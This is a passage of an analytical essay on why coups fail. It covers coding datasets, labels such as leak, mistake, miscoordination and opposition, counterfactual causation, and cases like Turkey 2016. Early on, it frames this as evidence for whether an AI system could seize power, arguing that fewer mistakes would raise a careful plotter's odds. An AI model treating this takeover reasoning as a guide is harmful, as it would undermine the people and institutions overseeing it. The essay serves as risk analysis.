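# Attributing coup failure to plotter error or defender strength

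## How coup attempts are counted and what the counts leave out

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to remove the government, usually within hours or days. About half of the recorded attempts since 1950 failed. Accounts of the failures often blame a mistake, such as a conspirator talking or a signal not reaching the unit waiting for it. It is harder to show that the mistake caused the defeat than these accounts suggest.

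Take North Yemen in October 1978. Two infantry brigades, the military police and a group of civilians in the capital rose against the government and came very close to winning. Then the government arrested one key conspirator, the rebel units lost contact with each other, and the coup collapsed. The armoured units and the air force had also stayed loyal. Laqueur (1984), in *The Soviet Union and the Third World*, a study for the US Department of Defense, gives the arrest and the loyal forces together as the reason for the failure. But they suggest quite different lessons. If the arrest was decisive, plotters who had not hung their communications on one man would have taken the country. If the tanks and aircraft were decisive, better communications would have bought the rebels a longer battle and the same defeat. So did the blunder defeat the coup, or did the defender? ("Plotter" here means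 whoever tries to seize power. "Defender" means everyone whose action, or refusal to join, can stop the attempt, which takes in loyal troops, guards, intelligence services and crowds.)

Whether coups fail because of plotter error or defender strength matters for forecasts about AI. One reason to doubt that an AI system could seize power is that the attempt would take many steps, and the system's own mistakes would probably ruin one of them. Human plotters make mistakes and lose about half the time, but this supports the argument only if the mistakes caused the losses. If most failed coups lost because of plotters' mistakes, a plotter who makes fewer should win far more often, which is bad news if AI systems become more careful than human plotters. If most lost to defenders who would also have beaten a competent attempt, making fewer mistakes would help a plotter much less, and the defender's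 strength would be the main concern.

Before anyone can sort the failures, somebody has to decide what counts as one.

### What counts as an attempt, and as a success

Counts of coup attempts most commonly start from the definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which is an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt can qualify even if nobody dies. "Illegal" excludes ordinary political pressure, such as when a Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. "Overt" excludes plots and rumours. "State elites" excludes rebels, crowds and foreign armies, so the Tanzanian invasion that drove out Idi Amin in 1979 is not a coup. "The sitting executive" excludes mutinies over pay or food.

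Several earlier researchers counted only coup attempts by soldiers, but Powell and Thyne have good reason to include others. In 1962 the prime minister of Senegal, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. A soldiers-only rule would exclude his attempt and others that failed because the army stayed out. This would raise the measured success rate and hide one of the main ways defenders win.

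Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. By this rule, the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered asking instead whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, but rejected this test because it requires knowing what the plotters wanted, and coup leaders nearly always say they want democracy.

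The seven-day rule is easy to apply, but it makes the causes of failure harder to study because it doesn't count a coup as a failure if resistance took more than a week to defeat it. In November 1979 a Bolivian colonel, Alberto Natusch Busch, seized the presidency and held it for about two weeks, until rival army factions and the trade unions forced him out. Under the rule, his coup is a success. If the same opponents had forced him out on the sixth day, it would be a failure and a clear case of effective opposition. The rule also puts a coup that held the capital for five days in the same category as one that never got out of the barracks.

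### The base rate, and what it depends on

Powell and Thyne began with 14 earlier lists of coups, with 2,141 entries for 1950 to 2006. Merging entries that described the same event left 1,259 alleged coups. They checked these against each other and against news archives, mainly the *New York Times*, and rejected 809. A further search of the news up to 2010 added seven. The final total was 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded and 230 failed.

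The success rate varies somewhat by place and time. It ranges from a third of the 12 attempts in Europe to 56% of the 59 in Asia, and 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. Later updates have hardly changed the overall rate. The version documented in *Powell-Thyne coup data (V2015.09.30)* has 236 successes and 238 failures. *coups and regimes*, an online text that uses the same definition, reports 491 coups since 1950, about half of them successful. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

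The "about half" figure is stable as long as the counting rule stays the same. Powell and Thyne discarded 167 candidate events because nobody had made an overt move against the executive. Most of these were plots and rumours. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and it is unclear whether they would ever have acted. Powell and Thyne leave such events out partly because large news organisations often miss them and partly because governments invent them. They cite Harvey Kebschull, who described some plots in an earlier study of failed coups as "deliberately contrived nonsense" that gives a regime an excuse for repression.

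These are good reasons to leave plots out of a clean list of events, but leaving them out makes it harder to learn why coups fail. A real plot that the police break up in advance is also a failed bid for power, and for the defender it is close to the best kind.

Laqueur and his collaborators at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), then part of Georgetown University, by contrast, counted foiled plots as failed coups. Their survey covers 1969 to 1983, though the second half of 1983 is incomplete, and lists 216 coups in 73 countries, of which 83 (38%) succeeded and 133 failed. They counted every disturbance involving armed forces that aimed at state power, and allowed that a failure "may occur as early as the conspiratorial stage". They knew that regimes fabricate conspiracies, but required only that the intent to seize power be reasonably clear. At least 20 of the 133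 failures are plots that the authorities stopped before anyone moved.

Those 20 explain only part of the gap between the two sources, since removing them raises the success rate in the CSIS survey only to about 42%. The other differences in the rules do not explain the rest, because applying Powell and Thyne's rules would lower the rate again. They would remove several events that Laqueur counts as successes, including a seizure of extra powers by Uruguay's own president in 1973, a landing by French troops in the Central African Republic in 1979, and a Bolivian coup of October 1970 that collapsed within days. Thin documentation is a likelier explanation. Many of the survey's failures are entries of a line or two that give no detail, and a researcher who requires press confirmation of each event will have to leave out a good number of them.

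The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, allows a cleaner test because it applies one set of procedures and labels conspiracies separately. Its latest version covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. Counting the conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%.

| Source and counting rule | Events | Successes | Success rate |
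|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, overt attempts, 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| The same, plus the 167 events with no overt move | 624 | 227 | 36.4% |
| Laqueur, plots included, 1969–1983 | 216 | 83 | 38.4% |
| The same, minus 20 plots stopped in advance | 196 | 83 | 42.3% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies, 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |
| The same, with conspiracies | 1,161 | 472 | 40.7% |

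The second row is a rough calculation that treats all 167 discarded events as genuine failures, though some surely were not. Its result is still close to the other two counts that include plots. The failure rate is either half or three in five, depending largely on whether plots are counted.

The rule affects the apparent causes of failure even more. A leak here means that the defender learns of the plot before the plotters intend. Nearly every genuine plot that the authorities break up in advance involves a leak, so a list that excludes plots also excludes most of the leaks that let the authorities stop a coup before it began. The list includes only those leaks after which the plotters went ahead anyway.

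Suppose, for illustration, that leaks caused 23 of the 230 failures in Powell and Thyne's list, or 10%. If we add the 167 discarded events and treat each as a failure caused by a leak, leaks account for 190 of 397 failures, or 48%. The share rises only because the list has changed. The 48% is too high, because some of those plots were government inventions and the plotters may have abandoned others for their own reasons. But anyone who reports that leaks are a rare or common cause of coup failure should state which list they used.

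Some coup attempts are also missing from every list. A change of chief executive is hard to miss, but a failed attempt in a country with few foreign reporters can go unreported. Powell and Thyne could find no evidence for 171 of their candidate events, and they found no statistically significant clustering of these cases by region or year. That test does not address whether failures go missing more often than successes. They probably do, in which case the true failure rate for overt attempts is somewhat above one half.

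### What the codebooks record in place of causes

Powell and Thyne's codebook shows that their large dataset does not record why each attempt failed. The final file has seven columns: country name, country code, year, month, day, outcome (1 for failure, 2 for success) and the source that verified the event. They also publish the full file of candidate events, which flags the reason for each exclusion. A researcher who wants to restore the excluded plots can filter for events that lacked an overt move.

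The Cline Center dataset is richer, with 29 variables for each of its 1,161 events. Its published description lists variables for the outcome, the type of actor who began the coup, the fate of the deposed leader and involvement by foreign governments. None of these variables records why a coup failed. According to the documentation in *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset*, the variable "unrealized" covers both unsuccessful coups and plots. An analyst who compares "realized" with "unrealized" therefore gets the lower success rate, perhaps without noticing.

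The line between an attempt and a plot is not fixed either. The Cline Center first classified the December 2022 events in Brazil as an attempted coup and later as a conspiracy. In another revision, it added 66 events after reviewing those that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

*Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) presents a third global dataset, Colpus. It fills gaps in earlier data about who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the ruling regime, and it sorts coups into types on that basis. The types could help indirectly in explaining failure, since an insider in the palace guard faces a different defender from a major in a provincial garrison, but they don't record what went wrong. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) includes leaders' names and the number of deaths. It also codes successful, failed, plotted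 and alleged coups separately, which at least lets users choose which ones to count.

When the causes of a coup's outcome are recorded, they are in the prose. Laqueur gave the CSIS survey the subtitle "The How and Why, Causes of Success and Failure", yet the fuller entries have headings only for operational detail, motives, foreign involvement and internal effects. A reader has to find the cause in the operational narrative, which may be a paragraph on which regiments moved or, for Abu Dhabi in 1973, a single remark that the authorities reported preventing a putsch. The Cline Center publishes a 365-page document of sources for its events, which researchers could search for causes in the same way. They would have to assign the causes by hand, and the Center has already dropped several variables from its dataset because agreement between coders was too low.

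## Four labels for a failed coup: mistake, leak, miscoordination and opposition

Researchers who code the causes of coup failure by hand need labels that two people would apply in the same way, and everyday explanations are too loose for this. In December 2025, soldiers in Benin tried and failed to overthrow the government. Hashim's *Benin* (2025), published in a Nigerian magazine the same day, attributed the failure to cracks that opened in the military during the planning and led to failed execution. "Cracks" could mean that officers refused to join, that somebody informed on the plot, or that the plotters quarrelled and botched the job. A government trying to prevent another coup would respond differently to each of these.

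Most explanations of failed coups come down to one or more of four things.

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Execution mistake | The plotters did something in the attempt that a competent plotter with the same information would have avoided |
| Leak | The defender learned of the plot before the plotters intended |
| Miscoordination | Too few potential supporters acted together, though together they could have won |
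| Opposition | The resistance would have defeated the attempt even if the plotters had carried it out competently |

The labels overlap because they describe different things. A leak is a matter of who knew what and when, which a good archive can settle. Calling something a mistake is a judgement about the plotters' conduct. Miscoordination and opposition are claims about what would have happened otherwise, which no document can settle by itself. If loyal tanks defeat a coup whose leaders got lost, the tanks count as opposition only if they would also have defeated leaders who knew the way. A single failed coup can therefore have a leak, two mistakes and effective opposition.

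Opposition includes much that happens before anyone fires a shot. Defence in Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016) points out that a regime can stop a coup by preventing routine exercises or refusing to issue ammunition. A platoon that arrives at the palace with empty rifles because the regime withheld ammunition looks incompetent, but the cause is opposition. Opposition also includes crowds, which coders may well undercount. According to *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017), a monograph from ICNC, a centre that studies nonviolent conflict, most of the literature on military coups largely ignores civil society and concentrates on palace intrigue and leaders' personalities.

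Miscoordination is hard to tell apart from opposition. The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed officers in Ghana who had been on either side of several coups. War on the Rocks reports that most of them said their own politics had little to do with their choice, and that they went with the side more likely to win. Officers like these who keep their troops in barracks might have joined the coup if others had, but an observer can't easily distinguish them from officers who support the president and would not have joined in any case.

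The failed coup in Haiti in April 1989 is hard to label. Four officers abducted the country's ruler, General Prosper Avril, and drove him to the airport to deport him, but his guards rescued him there. The attempt collapsed when another general, Herard Abraham, turned down the rebels' offer of the presidency. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), a data appendix that describes failed coups one by one, records both events. The rescue was ordinary resistance, but the refusal is ambiguous. Abraham may have opposed the coup, or he may have seen that it was already losing and would have accepted the offer an hour earlier.

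### Three standards for a mistake

People use "mistake" in at least three senses and often switch between them. A mistake can be a departure from what the plotters had planned (the plan standard), from what a competent plotter would have done with the same information (the competence standard), or from what would have worked (the hindsight standard).

The three can differ on a single act. In August 1982 some 2,000 of the 2,500 men in the Kenyan air force rebelled. According to Laqueur, they had planned to move on 8 August, when President Daniel arap Moi would be abroad, but for unknown reasons they moved a week early. The army did not join them, but defended the government quarter and retook the radio station.

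Going early was plainly a mistake by the plan standard. Whether it was a mistake by the competence standard depends on why the plotters did it. If they had learned that arrests were coming, waiting for the planned date would have been the blunder. By the hindsight standard, it depends on what the army would have done a week later. If the army would have crushed the rebels on either date, the timing wasn't the mistake.

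Only the hindsight standard depends on the outcome. A coder could apply the other two without knowing who won, and would find mistakes and leaks in successful coups too. In August 1953, somebody tipped off the Iranian prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, about a CIA-backed plan to remove him. He arrested the colonel who had come to dismiss him, and the Shah fled to Italy. The plotters still won within days. If they had lost, most accounts would probably attribute the failure to the tip-off. In Grenada in 1979, the prime minister's 500-strong defence force was warned of the coup but saw no reason to fight.

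The hindsight standard is also far too easy to satisfy. A critic who is free to imagine alternatives can nearly always find one that would have won, and if there was none, the critic can say that the mistake was to try at all. The Conversation's *The coup in Gabon surprised everyone* comes close to saying this. In 2019 a lieutenant and a small group of soldiers tried to overthrow President Ali Bongo, and failed quickly because neither the wider military nor the public joined them. The article faults the plotters for not factoring in their realistic odds of success. That may be fair criticism of the lieutenant. But if attempting a coup against long odds counts as plotter error, then every defeat by a strong defender is plotter error, and the opposition label never applies. An execution mistake must therefore be an action *in* the attempt, separate from the decision to make it.

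The competence standard is therefore the more useful one. It is hard to apply, because a coder has to know what the plotters knew, and dead or imprisoned plotters leave poor records. Coders will also disagree about how much to expect of a competent plotter. But evidence can inform these disagreements, whereas no evidence could show that a failed coup was free of mistakes by the hindsight standard.

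### Mistakes and bad luck

Bad luck can ruin a coup even when nobody makes a mistake. Bad luck here means an event that hurt the plotters and was just as likely to happen to a competent plotter in the same position.

Zambia in October 1980 looks like a simple example. A group of senior officers, businessmen, lawyers and former politicians had assembled a gang of 200 armed men, most of them dissidents from Shaba province in neighbouring Zaire, to overthrow President Kenneth Kaunda. The day before the planned coup, the police came across the gang by accident. Two of the rebels died in a gun battle, and the police captured the rest.

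This was a leak, even though nobody talked. At least the timing was also bad luck. But 200 armed men are hard to hide, and how long to hide them is partly the plotters' choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the police have a 2% chance each day of stumbling on the camp. The risk of discovery is 6% if the plotters keep the gang there for three days and 45% if they keep it there for thirty (1 − 0.98³⁰). If they wait a month for no good reason and the police find them on the last day, the discovery is an accident, but the plotters still made a mistake by running such a high risk. Laqueur doesn't say how long the wait was but calls the coup "amateurish", which is some reason to suspect a mistake. A coder should mark opposition as "unknown", because Kaunda's army never had to fight the coup, and its defeat of this gang shows little about how it would have done against one that attacked on schedule.

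The Sudanese case of July 1976 is closer to pure bad luck. About 1,500 men, some Sudanese exiles but most from elsewhere in North Africa, crossed the desert from Libya, where they had received weapons and training. They planned to reach Khartoum just as President Jaafar Numeiri's plane landed from a trip abroad, but he landed an hour early and escaped the first attack. The invaders still occupied the capital and disarmed many army and police units, and some Sudanese soldiers mutinied and joined them. But Numeiri was free to coordinate a counterattack. Troops from outside the city, nearly all loyal, retook it in 36 hours of street fighting, with help from Egyptian forces and from Sudanese forces based in Egypt.

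The invaders seem to have followed their plan, and the early landing was mostly bad luck. They were competent enough to bring 1,500 men across a desert to within an hour of a moving target, though arguably they should not have let the coup depend on an aircraft arriving on time, or should at least have posted a lookout at the airport.

It is less clear that the coup failed because of the early landing. In July 1971, Communist officers imprisoned Numeiri and held Khartoum for three days, but they still lost when loyal troops and forces from Egypt arrived. They also lost their intended head of state when Libya forced down his plane on his way home. The plotters of 1976 were unlucky to miss the president, but catching him would not have guaranteed success. The army outside the capital is a strong reason to apply the opposition label.

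The December 1975 coup in Bangladesh is the strongest candidate for a simple mistake in Laqueur's survey. Junior tank officers had surrounded the capital, Dacca, with their tanks and were considering turning on the military ruler, General Zia Rahman. A few of them drove all over the city without finding the palace, which a competent plotter would have located beforehand. The error is stranger because officers from the same group had led the August coup, in which they surrounded the presidential palace and killed the country's leader, Sheikh Mujib.

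Yet Laqueur does not blame the lost tanks for the failure. Zia apparently talked the officers out of moving against him and persuaded the two tank units to return to their depot a hundred miles away. Only a few crews had got lost, and the rest could still threaten the city when their officers gave up. The lost tanks may have weakened the officers' nerve, or they may have made no difference.

### One failure with two labels

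On 25 November 1981 South African mercenaries under Michael Hoare tried to seize the Seychelles. Laqueur attributes their failure to the security force that President Albert René had built up with Tanzanian help, which was more than a match for them, "if only because of superior numbers". A coder who read this would label the failure "opposition" without looking for another cause.

The better-known accounts start earlier, at the airport. The mercenaries arrived posing as tourists, with weapons hidden in their luggage. A customs officer found one of the weapons, and shooting began before the mercenaries had planned to fight. A coder who starts from this discovery will label the failure a "leak". In some accounts, the man carrying the weapon had joined the queue for goods to declare, so the coder should add "mistake". If the officer simply picked him for a search, the coder should add "bad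 luck", with the same reservation as in Zambia, since the plotters chose to bring weapons through customs.

These coders agree on the facts. The discovery explains why the fight started at the airport that day, and the numbers on each side may explain who won. Both labels are correct if René's force would also have beaten the mercenaries had they got through customs and attacked when they chose.

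Surprise might not have been enough for the 1981 plotters. It had worked for René himself in 1977, when he took the islands with a group of armed supporters. They seized the few firearms the police had, with one casualty on each side. But there was hardly any armed force to surprise in 1977, and by 1981 René had built one. The leak label is fairly secure and the opposition label is plausible. Someone who read only Laqueur's sentence would think opposition was certainly the cause and would not learn about the leak.

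(Powell and Thyne's definition would probably exclude the Seychelles raid and perhaps the Sudanese invasion too, since outsiders did much of the fighting. The problem with the labels is the same either way.)

### Turkey, July 2016

The attempted coup in Turkey on the night of 15 July 2016 left far more evidence than any of these, but it is harder to code.

According to Turkish officials and prosecutors, an army officer went to the national intelligence service that afternoon and reported a plan to seize its chief. The service alerted the general staff, which grounded military aircraft and ordered armoured vehicles to stay in their barracks. In this account, the plotters had intended to start at about three in the morning, but they feared exposure and started that evening instead, while people in the cities were still awake. It is still disputed how much the informant knew and why the warning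 did not lead to a stronger response.

The plotters did well at first. DW's *Coup failure* (2016), published three days after the coup attempt, describes dozens of strike teams moving on targets in Ankara and Istanbul. They captured the chief of staff and other top commanders, the army and gendarmerie headquarters, the state broadcaster and the main transport choke points. The armed forces later counted 8,651 soldiers, 35 planes and 37 helicopters on the plotters' side.

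President Recep Tayyip Erdogan was on holiday on the south-west coast and left before a helicopter team arrived to seize him. Shortly after midnight he spoke to a television station over FaceTime and called the public into the streets. Mosques also called people out. Attackers at the presidential palace in Ankara met fierce resistance and never took it. The police, who had mostly stayed neutral, turned on the plotters, and the coup was over by morning.

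Later accounts of this night differ from the first reports on several details. DW reported that Erdogan escaped "with minutes to spare", while some later reconstructions put the gap at more than an hour. It listed the head of the navy among the captured commanders, but the Turkish press later reported that he spent nine hours on the move that night and had 140 phone conversations. It named three senior generals as the leaders, but a later Turkish report described one of them as a puppet of younger staff officers. Some Turks suspected that Erdogan had staged the coup himself, a theory DW considered and rejected.

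What would a coder make of all this? Every one of the four labels has a respectable case.

A leak would explain much else about the coup's failure. If the tip-off forced the plotters to start about six hours early, it also made it possible for crowds to reach the tanks and for people to follow events on television. Several apparent blunders, such as the slow move against private broadcasters, could be the result of rushing. DW reported early on that the plotters had achieved total surprise, which is hard to reconcile with the officials' account. The general staff received the warning hours before the plotters moved, but the plotters still captured its chief, and Erdogan has said that he first heard of the coup from his brother-in-law. So the leak seems to have hurt the plotters mainly by making them hurry, and much less by preparing the defender.

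Within days, an analysis published in the Bangkok Post attributed the coup's failure to mistakes, citing "poor planning and ineptitude". No public figure appeared at the head of the coup to show that powerful people supported it. The plotters left the internet and the mobile network running, which let Erdogan broadcast and news of the protests against the coup spread. They had no visible allies among parties or civil society groups. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said the coup did not look brilliantly planned.

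Turkish history makes the 2016 plotters' failure to recruit a public figure look especially careless. Esen (2020), in *Praetorian Army in Action*, describes how a small group of junior officers overthrew the government in 1960 after choosing a respected general, Cemal Gürsel, as their titular leader. Gürsel had no direct part in the coup, but the commander of the Third Army refused to join until he heard that Gürsel was in charge. Competent plotters in 2016 would surely have known that a respected leader could help win over other commanders.

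But the plotters seem to have known this. Hulusi Akar, the captured chief of the general staff, later testified that his captors asked him to sign and read out their declaration, and that he refused. If so, the coup had no public face mainly because Akar resisted. A coder could still fault the plotters for having no substitute, but what looks like the best evidence of their incompetence would belong mostly under opposition. There is a similar doubt about the phone network, since Defence in Depth notes that smartphones have made it harder for any plotter to stop a government talking to the public.

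DW's list of errors is somewhat more convincing. The plotters underestimated the palace defences, failed to arrest the prime minister and the interior minister, and did not win over enough of the police. Calling these mistakes by the competence standard still requires knowing what the plotters could have found out about the palace beforehand, and whether any approach would have won over the police.

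The case for miscoordination rests on the people who waited before taking sides. The police stayed largely neutral for the first few hours and moved strongly against the coup only once it was clear that Erdogan was free, as people do when they want to be on the winning side. The plotters' small numbers did not doom them either. According to Esen, small factions with very limited support from the military leadership also staged the coups of 1960, 1962 and 1963. The first toppled a government with strong popular support, while a weaker government put down the other two.

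The miscoordination label fits only if the coup had enough potential supporters to win, which is doubtful for 2016. DW reports that even groups with a history of sympathy for coups, such as the business elite, strongly opposed this one. A retired lieutenant general later said that the coup would have happened if the soldiers had not said no. If they said no because they rejected the coup, rather than because they expected it to lose, better signals would not have persuaded them to join.

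The case for opposition is that a well-run coup met a defender with unusual depth. DW judged the plotters' strategy "solid and comprehensive" and their execution "not maladroit". They captured commanders and headquarters and had a large advantage in firepower, but still lost to palace guards, police, party irregulars and crowds. Esen notes that none of the governments in the earlier Turkish coups had mobilised the masses as this one did. A lieutenant colonel on the plotters' side reportedly said he realised they had failed when he heard the mosques reciting the *sela*, a prayer usually recited to announce a death.

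Yet DW, which gives the plotters more credit than most, also says they might have won if the helicopter team had arrived a few minutes earlier or the palace had fallen. If a few minutes would have reversed the result, the resistance would not have defeated a competent attempt, and the failure doesn't count as opposition under the strict definition. DW partly resolves this by distinguishing between seizing power temporarily, which the plotters could have done, and holding the country, which they would have struggled to do without a long and bloody conflict. On that view, the defender might have been too weak to prevent a takeover on the night but strong enough to reverse one later. Under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, the same coup could then have been recorded as a success.

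The claim about the few minutes also assumes that capturing the president would have been decisive. Coup handbooks treat this as a key objective, but the Sudanese Communists captured their president in 1971 and their coup still failed. According to *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025), researchers had not yet tested empirically whether capturing the president leads to success.

On this evidence, "leak" is the label a coder can apply to Turkey most confidently, provided the officials' account of the tip-off is broadly right. The plotters probably also made some execution mistakes, though fewer than the early verdicts suggested. The opposition was probably strong enough to stop them from holding the country, but it is uncertain whether it would have stopped a better-timed attempt on the first night. The case for miscoordination is the weakest of the four. Another careful coder could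 reasonably rank the labels differently, as DW and the Bangkok Post reached opposite verdicts on the plotters' competence in the same week, from much the same events.

### The case for clean coding

Some failures are simpler than Turkey's. Plots sometimes collapse before they meet any resistance, well-supported ones sometimes lose a direct fight, and Laqueur's survey has examples that seem to need only one label.

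The failure of a 1977 plot in Jordan was due to a leak. Military plotters asked the Soviet Union for help, and the Soviets reportedly tipped off King Hussein, who arrested the conspirators in time. A coder might reasonably label the 1978 attempt in the Dominican Republic "miscoordination", because the plotters failed to gather support. Police units interrupted the vote count in an election that the opposition was winning, then let it go ahead when they realised that no other armed forces would support them. The 1977 attempt in Angola failed because of opposition, or something very close to it. So many army units joined the rebels that the government needed massive help from Cuban troops and two days of heavy fighting to win. A good part of the list consists of cases like these, which a coder could label without much trouble.

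Researchers can code the causes of a coup's failure even though this requires judging what would have happened under other conditions. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* made a similar judgement when it coded whether each failed coup that Powell and Thyne recorded in autocracies would, had it succeeded, have replaced the whole regime or only its leader. It relied on objective facts about each attempt, such as whether the plotters were junior officers, relatives of the ruler or members of the ruler's ethnic group, and on rules for common situations. It also published a short rationale for every case and acknowledged that the final judgement was partly subjective. A dataset on the causes of failure could do the same, so that other researchers could check and dispute the reasoning.

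Some cases may seem to fit a single label only because so little is known about them. Laqueur gives Jordan only a few lines, writing that very little is known and that Jordan denies the event. The Dominican police may have given up for lack of army support, but the United States was also threatening to cut off aid, and nobody has shown that the rest of the armed forces were ever likely to join. In Jamaica in 1980, a man openly announced his coup all over the island until the authorities arrested him. This would be an even clearer case of a mistake, but the failure looked so deliberate that people suspected the prime minister of arranging it.

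The cases with fuller records, such as Sudan and Turkey, each get several labels. This may be because complicated failures generate longer accounts, but thin records can also hide labels. The Seychelles raid looked like a one-label case until a second account added the customs search, and the same could well happen with Jordan or Angola. Researchers could test this by coding a sample of coups from short entries and then again from fuller accounts. If the second round kept adding labels, thin records would explain much of why some coups appear to need only one.

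Until somebody does that, a coder should mark each of the four labels separately as "yes", "no" or "unknown" rather than pick one as the cause. Zambia would get a "yes" for leak and an "unknown" for opposition. If coders had to choose one label, they would list Zambia as a leak, and readers could easily conclude that Kaunda would have fallen if the police had ignored the plot.

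## Would the coup have succeeded without the mistake?

The counterfactual test is the usual method for judging whether Kaunda would have fallen if the police had missed the gang. It involves supposing that one factor had been different and considering whether the outcome would have been different too. A mistake passes this test, and is called a *fatal mistake*, if the attempt would have succeeded against the same defender without it.

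Courts use the same test for causation, and it works well when only one thing stopped the plotters. In most failed coups, though, the plotters made some mistakes and also faced a defender, and the test can then give odd answers.

### Where the test goes wrong

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie 1965) discusses an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the straw. Either alone would have burned the barn, so neither passes the test, though something obviously caused the fire. Mackie concludes that our ordinary idea of a cause doesn't settle such cases.

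Suppose a rebel column takes a wrong turn and never reaches the palace, where a loyal tank battalion would have destroyed it. The coup would fail even if the tanks were absent, because the column never arrives. But it would also fail without the wrong turn, so the mistake is not fatal and the failure is attributed to the opposition.

A coup can also fail because of two mistakes, either of which would have been enough. For example, a column might get lost and also have forgotten its ammunition, when it would have won if it had made neither mistake. Correcting either one alone changes nothing, so neither counts as fatal, but the failure can't be attributed to opposition either. A coder who tests one mistake at a time will find no cause, so coders need to test mistakes together as well as separately.

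The reverse happens when one event does damage in two ways. In Mackie's cricket example, an injured wicket-keeper cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Preventing only one of these problems would not have saved the match, but preventing the injury would have. The reported tip-off in Turkey may have worked the same way, since it rushed the plotters and brought the coup forward to an hour when crowds could gather.

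A different problem, which philosophers call pre-emption, arises when one cause produces an outcome that another would have produced anyway. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) gives a standard example in which an assassin poisons a victim's drink while a backup stands ready to do it if the assassin doesn't. The assassin clearly killed the victim, but the act fails the test because the victim would have died either way. Zambia may be a similar case. The police stopped the gang, but if the army would have crushed it the next day, the discovery made no difference to who ruled the country.

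Pre-emption is a serious objection to the test as a definition of "cause", but a much weaker objection to using the test to work out what more careful plotters would have achieved. A historian who writes that the police stopped the coup is right, whatever the army would have done. Someone who wants to know whether a better-hidden gang would have taken Zambia needs the counterfactual answer, and here the test gives it correctly.

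Finally, two factors can both pass the test. Suppose the North Yemeni rebels of 1978 would have won if their key conspirator had stayed free, and would also have won if the armoured units had not stayed loyal. Then an analyst who blames the arrest and an analyst who credits the armoured units' loyalty are both right. It would be wrong to assume that if one factor was decisive, the other wasn't.

### The defender is part of how a mistake causes failure

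Mackie's account of causes explains why this happens so often. Experts investigate a house fire and conclude that a short-circuit caused it. They mean that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire, and that the other conditions would not have been enough without it. They don't mean that the short-circuit was necessary, because an overturned stove could also have burned the house. They also don't mean that it was sufficient, because it would have done nothing without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place.

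Mackie calls this an INUS condition, meaning an *i*nsufficient but *n*ecessary part of a condition that is itself *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient. In his notation, the fire happens if and only if (A and X) or Y, where A is the short-circuit, X is the other conditions it needed, and Y is every other way the fire could have started.

A leak causes a coup to fail only if a defender acts on the information. In Grenada in 1979, the prime minister's force learned of the coup in advance but ignored the warning, and the coup succeeded. Most mistakes depend on the defender in the same way. A column that arrives at the palace three hours late can still capture it if it is undefended. There are exceptions, such as plotters who blow themselves up, but saying that a mistake caused the failure usually implies something about the defender.

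On Mackie's account, the fire experts need evidence that the short-circuit and its surroundings were enough to start the fire, and that nothing else sufficient was present. They get the second kind of evidence by tracing the actual course of the fire. Similarly, someone who blames a coup's failure on a leak has to show that the leak led to the arrests and that no loyal battalion would have defeated the coup anyway. Short accounts of coups often skip the second part because the battalion may never have left its barracks.

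### Different from what?

"Would the coup have succeeded without the mistake?" is still an incomplete question, because the plotters might have done any of several things instead. Mackie gives the example of a man with skin cancer who was exposed to radiation. The radiation may explain why he developed cancer now and not earlier, but it can't explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not.

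Whether a mistake explains a coup's failure depends on what the coup is compared with. Suppose plotters leave the telephone network running and lose. Compared with a flawless attempt, that mistake may have been decisive. But if most plotters leave the phones on, including those who win, the mistake does not explain why this attempt did worse than an average one. Two analysts could argue about the same coup without noticing that they are making different comparisons.

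A mistake was fatal if the same attempt would have succeeded with that mistake corrected. Defender strength explains the failure if even a competent attempt would have failed, and testing this may mean correcting several mistakes at once. A flawless attempt is usually the wrong comparison for sorting failures because almost any defender would lose to plotters with perfect information and luck. An average attempt helps explain why some coups do better than others, but using it as the comparison hides any mistake that most plotters make.

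Imagining the coup without the mistake also requires deciding how the defender would respond. If the plotters attack the east gate instead of the west gate, it would be unreasonable to assume that all the guards stay at the west gate. "The same defender" should mean the same forces with the same loyalties, free to respond to what the plotters do.

In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) shows how much these responses can matter. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow had argued that if the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914, the First World War would probably never have happened. He reasoned that by 1917 Russia's growing power would have forced Germany into a more defensive strategy. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen this coming and had an even stronger motive to fight before it was too late, so the imagined change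 leads back to war.

Levy calls this a redirecting counterfactual. His other example is the Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965, which people often cite as a cause of American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would be along soon. Similarly, if a plot has a hundred members and one would-be informer loses his nerve, another may talk the next day. In Zambia there was less time for a second leak, since the police found the gang only a day before the planned attack.

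### Rules for imagining a different coup

Critics have long complained that counterfactual history is a parlour game in which people imagine whatever suits them. Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, first published in 1996, proposed six criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. In Levy's account of them, a good counterfactual should:

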